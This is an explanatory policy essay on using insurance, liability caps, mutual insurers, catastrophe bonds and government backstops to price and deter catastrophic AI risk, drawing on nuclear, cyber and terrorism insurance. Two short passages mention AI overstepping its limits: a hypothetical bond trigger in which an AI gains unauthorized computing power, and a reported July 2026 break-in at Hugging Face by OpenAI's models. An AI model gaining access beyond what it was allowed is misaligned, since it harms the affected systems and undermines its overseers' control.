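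Critics call the cap on liability a subsidy that protects owners from the cost of the worst accidents. Supporters answer that victims get money faster and more reliably than they would through ordinary lawsuits. The 2011 Fukushima disaster caused more than $90 billion of damage to the public. The Congressional Research Service calculates that liability for a similar accident at three American reactors would be capped at $47.8 billion, and Congress would have to decide what to do about the rest.

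The size of the subsidy depends on the probability of the worst accident, which no insurer has to estimate. If that accident would cost $100 billion, $83.7 billion of the cost is above the cap. At a chance of one in 100,000 per reactor per year, the public bears an average cost of $837,000 a year for each reactor, somewhat less than the insurance premium at a one-reactor site. At a chance of one in 10,000, the public bears $8.4 million.

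The Price-Anderson Act's cap on nuclear liability may have only a limited effect on how careful a utility's owners are, because limited liability would cap their loss anyway. Abolishing the act's cap would increase their exposure only until claims reached the value of the company. The Department of Energy (2023) goes further and says that the indemnity it gives its own nuclear contractors "supports nuclear safety practices and outcomes". But the department depends on those contractors, so it has an interest in keeping the arrangement.

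### Do insurers prevent accidents or only pay for them?

Insured people may take less care because somebody else will pay, which economists call moral hazard. Insurers can counter it by inspecting customers, charging careless ones more or refusing to cover them. Trout reviews the evidence on which effect is larger. He works for AIUC, which sells AI cover, though he says the firm did not fund the research.

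Insurance's effect on safety varies by type of risk. In one American study, drivers who let their insurer monitor them were already safer than average and became 30% safer still. Insurance sometimes made firms more careless about frequent, minor pollution, but it seems to have made them more careful about oil spills and leaking storage tanks. Motor insurers also paid for crash tests long before the federal regulator ran its own.

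Most of the best-known successes come from mutuals, which are insurers owned by their customers. Trout, Dattani and Kvist, in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, describe the fire mutual that Benjamin Franklin founded in Philadelphia in 1752, which encouraged people to build in brick and improved firefighters' equipment. A mutual's customers keep whatever it saves by preventing fires, so they have a direct reason to pay for prevention.

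Cyber insurance has a poorer record. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff found that insurers set shallow security requirements and hire lawyers who help customers hide damaging evidence after a breach. This reduces what the insurer pays in court but makes the next breach more likely, because nobody learns from the last one.

Trout replies that cyber insurers have at least priced the overall risk well. In 2017, claims took only 32.4% of premiums, although the NotPetya malware alone cost insurers about $3 billion. But by Trout's own rule of thumb, a share below 40% suggests that an insurer is charging too much. Cyber policies also exclude or limit payments for many catastrophes, so good profits do not show that the insurers could have priced one. The profits also do not show that insurers prevented any breaches.

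Trout concludes from such cases that insurers reduce harm most when they specialize, cover a few large customers against catastrophes, and face little competition. Strict liability, which makes customers pay whether or not they were careless, helps because the insurer then gains less from legal manoeuvres and more from preventing accidents. He expects insurers to struggle when claims arrive decades late, when the law or the technology changes quickly, or when criminals cause the harm. Leading AI developers are few and large, which favours insurance, but all of these difficulties could apply to them.

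His point about competition conflicts with one of the six conditions for accurate estimates. A competing insurer that pays to make its customer safer may lose that customer to a rival, so a monopoly has more reason to invest in prevention. But a monopoly can also overcharge indefinitely, so its premiums may be a poor guide to how likely accidents are, even if it prevents more of them.

### Six proposals for AI

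The proposals for AI differ in who pays and how much. A federal backstop is a government promise to pay losses above a set level.

| Proposal | Who pays, and when | Up to | Conditions it would help to meet | Conditions still unmet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compulsory insurance | Developers, in yearly premiums, and insurers after a disaster | $2 billion or more per developer | Ability to pay, up to the limit | Timely losses, open competition |
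| Mutual insurer | All its member companies, after one member's disaster | Its funds and whatever members agree to add | Personal cost, two-sided cost | No common error, open competition |
| Punitive damages for near misses | The developer, after a smaller accident | The developer's assets | Timely losses | Personal cost for the court that makes the estimate |
| Catastrophe bonds | Investors, from money already set aside | $350–500 million at first | Ability to pay, open competition | Timely losses, no common error |
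| Federal backstop | Taxpayers after a disaster, then perhaps the industry | Whatever the law sets | Ability to pay | Personal cost, two-sided cost |
| Compulsory estimates of imaginary disasters | Nobody | Nothing | No common error, in part | Two-sided cost, personal cost, timely losses |

### Compulsory insurance and a mutual

In AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues for compulsory liability insurance. He objects to a rival plan that would let developers choose private organizations to check their safety, because those organizations would have no money at stake, whereas an insurer would have to pay if it approved a dangerous developer.

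Trout expects that if many AI firms had to buy about $100 million of general cover, insurers would compete to sell it, exclude catastrophes if the law let them, and work out the right price only as claims came in. The largest companies would buy it from insurers they own, so no outsider would have money at stake on their safety. He prefers to require only the leading developers to buy cover, at least $2 billion each, from an insurer they do not own and against named catastrophes such as biological attacks and the failure of critical infrastructure.

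Trout's conversations with insurers suggest that a few would cover several hundred million dollars, at a yearly premium of 6–10% of the coverage limit. He thinks nobody would sell coverage much beyond $500 million. He therefore proposes encouraging developers to form a mutual, and threatening to make the insurance industry form a pool like American Nuclear Insurers if the developers don't.

Anthropic expected to have about $250 billion in hand after its share sale, and another $2 billion would hardly change what victims could collect from a developer that rich. Even paid in full, it would cover only 0.02% of a $10 trillion catastrophe. The main benefit would be that an outsider with money at stake could inspect the company.

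*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, Trout and Kvist, 2026) proposes a mutual insurer owned by the leading AI companies. It would enforce standards, review members' incidents and share safety research. A related proposal on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) would make AI firms jointly liable for harm that a failed rival could not pay for, partly to encourage them to form such a mutual. If five developers each had to contribute up to $40 billion toward the damages from any member's disaster, victims could claim $200 billion, about twelve times what the nuclear industry provides.

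Each member would then have a reason to ask whether a rival's model was safe and would know enough to understand the answer. A member that thought a rival was paying too small a premium could lose billions by keeping quiet. But it could also exaggerate the danger to slow the rival down. Five companies that use similar methods could easily make the same mistake, and they all gain if the public thinks AI is safe. A catastrophe at one would also reduce the value of the others just when they had to pay.

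### Charging for near misses

None of this makes a developer pay for harm larger than the available insurance and assets. For that part of the risk, Weil separately proposes making developers strictly liable for harm from advanced AI. When a smaller accident showed that a developer had also risked an uninsurable disaster, courts would add punitive damages to reflect that risk.

Suppose a developer's conduct has a 10% chance of causing a $50 million accident and a one-in-1,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe. The expected loss from the catastrophe is $10 billion. If the smaller accident happened, a court could order the developer to pay $100 billion on top of compensation. At a 10% chance, the extra payment would average $10 billion, so the developer would face the expected cost of the catastrophe while courts could still collect the money. In the earlier example of a $1.6 trillion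 company, shareholders gain from a release if the chance of catastrophe is below about 3%. Accurate awards would lower that threshold to about 0.5%.

The difficulty is that the court has to estimate the one-in-1,000 chance. If it believed one in 10,000, the award would be $10 billion, and if it believed one in 100, it would be $1 trillion, more than most developers could pay. Jurors lose nothing if they are wrong, and the developer has to predict what they will believe. If insurers were allowed to cover these damages, they would have to predict jurors' beliefs as well as the risk from AI.

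Developers would also have a strong reason to hide small accidents, and they would pay nothing in advance for a catastrophe that came without smaller accidents first. The United States also has a constitutional obstacle. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be acceptable, and the award in the example is 2,000 times. The court has also allowed judges to consider harm that might have happened, but probably not on this scale.

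### Bonds that pay out after an AI disaster

AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes that AI developers issue catastrophe bonds like those used for hurricanes, with investors putting up the money in advance. Five developers would each pay about $10 million a year, enough to attract $350–500 million from investors. Developers with worse scores on an independent safety index would pay more.

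The proposal assumes an expected loss of 2% a year and adds a premium for uncertainty, so that investors would earn 10–14%. The 2% is a guess, not the output of a model. According to the proposal, a failure to sell the bonds would be a sign that the danger may be greater than developers or regulators assumed. But investors might refuse to buy them because they cannot judge the danger, or because an AI disaster would also reduce the value of their other investments. As with insurers' refusal to cover AI, an outsider would not know which reason mattered most.

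Court judgments would be an accurate trigger for payment but a slow one, as they were for asbestos claims. A measurable event, such as an AI gaining unauthorized access to more than a set amount of computing power, would settle quickly. If such events happened every few years, investors would learn whether they had charged enough, but they would learn mostly about the risk of break-ins rather than the catastrophes that might follow.

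### Terrorism insurance and the government

Before September 2001, American insurers usually covered terrorism in ordinary commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks of 11 September cost them $32.5 billion. Insurers then excluded terrorism or charged far more, and the premium per dollar of cover at Chicago's O'Hare Airport rose more than 275-fold. In 2002 Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, which makes insurers offer terrorism cover and pay the first part of any claims. The government pays most of the rest after a very large attack (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026). If total losses stay below a legal threshold, the Treasury must recover much or all of its money through surcharges on later commercial premiums.

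*Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) proposes a similar structure for AI. Developers would have to buy private insurance, an industry pool would pay for recurring smaller losses, and the federal government would reinsure the extremes. Victims would be more likely to receive compensation, but insurers' losses would be capped, and the officials who set the government's price would not lose money if they set it wrong. Surcharges after a disaster can also fall as heavily on careful companies as on the one that caused it. Trout thinks a backstop could work like a tax on danger if the government charged each developer according to its risk, and suggests that prediction markets might help set the charge. Those markets would have the same trouble with rare and distant events as other prediction markets.

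AI developers may already have a government backstop they don't pay for. The government rescued AIG without having collected a premium, and it would probably step in after a large AI disaster too. Charging developers a premium in advance, even a rough one, would at least make them pay something for this protection.

The terrorism law also requires all but small insurers to estimate losses from attacks that have never happened. Each year the Treasury describes a scenario, and insurers work out how much they, their customers and the government would pay. The 2026 scenario combines terrorists crashing a hijacked cargo plane into data centres in Virginia with a cyberattack on a large cloud provider. In an earlier scenario, an attack on nuclear plants, the total came to more than $240 billion. The programme costs only $4–7 million a year. Carpenter and colleagues propose a similar exercise for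 AI.

The Covid-19 pandemic gives the idea some support. Trout notes that life insurers, which had long modelled pandemics, coped fairly well, while business-interruption insurers had not considered long lockdowns and lost heavily. He concludes that insurers price dangers reasonably well once they have thought of them. But life insurers were also lucky, because Covid mostly killed people older than their typical customers.

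The terrorism exercise is limited in a more basic way because the Treasury asks insurers how much an attack would cost but not how likely it is, and they need both figures to set a price. Insurers also report their estimates without trading on them, so they lose little by answering carelessly. Comparing hundreds of answers can reveal disagreement about the cost, but the insurers could all still be wrong about the likelihood.

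### Would the premium be an estimate?

Supporters of these schemes hope that an insurer with its own money at stake would estimate the danger better than anyone does now. The nuclear industry offers an encouraging example. Trout cites a 1981 study that inferred from premiums that insurers expected a reactor core to suffer serious damage about once in every 400 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). The government's best-known study had estimated once in 20,000. According to Trout, a 1992 review of actual accidents found the insurers' figure more accurate.

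The American record since then fits the government's figure better. At the insurers' rate, about 95 reactors running for 40 years would have had nine or ten such accidents, but there has been none since Three Mile Island. Reactors probably became safer after that accident, so the insurers may have been right about the reactors of the time. Alternatively, they may have been charging for an accident they had just seen, or adding a large loading to the premium that looked like foresight when the accident rate turned out higher than the government had said.

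The loading on AI cover would be much larger. At Trout's range of 6–10%, $500 million of cover would cost $30–50 million, compared with about $1.1 million at a nuclear site. Depending on the loading, an insurer charging $40 million could see a 5% chance of paying the full amount or a 0.5% chance. A 10% chance of extinction over ten years is about 1% a year, which lies between those two estimates, so an outsider could not use the premium to judge between someone who feared that risk and someone who thought it absurd.

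Good records of smaller accidents would not settle how often to expect a catastrophe either. Suppose insurers recorded 20 AI accidents a year that cost more than $10 million, of which four cost more than $100 million. If the number kept falling by a factor of five for every tenfold increase in cost, an accident costing more than $10 trillion would happen about once in 780 years. If only two of the 20 had cost more than $100 million, the same method would give once in 50,000 years. Luck could easily account for the difference between two accidents and four, and a catastrophe might not follow the pattern of smaller accidents.

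A premium for AI catastrophe would at first be mostly a charge for the insurer's uncertainty. The best reply to this objection is that even a rough estimate would be useful if it covered a limited loss, somebody scored it, and the insurer had to revise it. Insurers could publish their expected loss separately from the loading, as issuers of catastrophe bonds already do. They could also forecast events that happen every year, such as the number of break-ins by AI agents, and a regulator could score those forecasts.

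In *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), Trout, Koyejo and colleagues suggest that insurers use performance tests of AI systems, because claims records would soon be out of date. They think cover in the billions is possible by 2030 if the industry cooperates, but that covering the most extreme risks would require a mutual insurer, bonds, special liability rules and government support. Many of them work for insurers, brokers or AI companies, which would benefit from a larger market.

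Insurers might also learn which developers are safer before they learn how dangerous any of them is. If the true chances of a $500 million claim were 0.1% for one developer and 0.2% for another, an insurer that believed they were 1% and 2% would overcharge both, but the higher premium would still give the riskier developer a reason to improve. Insurers would also have to update their estimates at every renewal. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, an insurer that had sold OpenAI $500 million of catastrophe cover would have had to decide whether to raise its estimate of the chance of a claim, and by how much.
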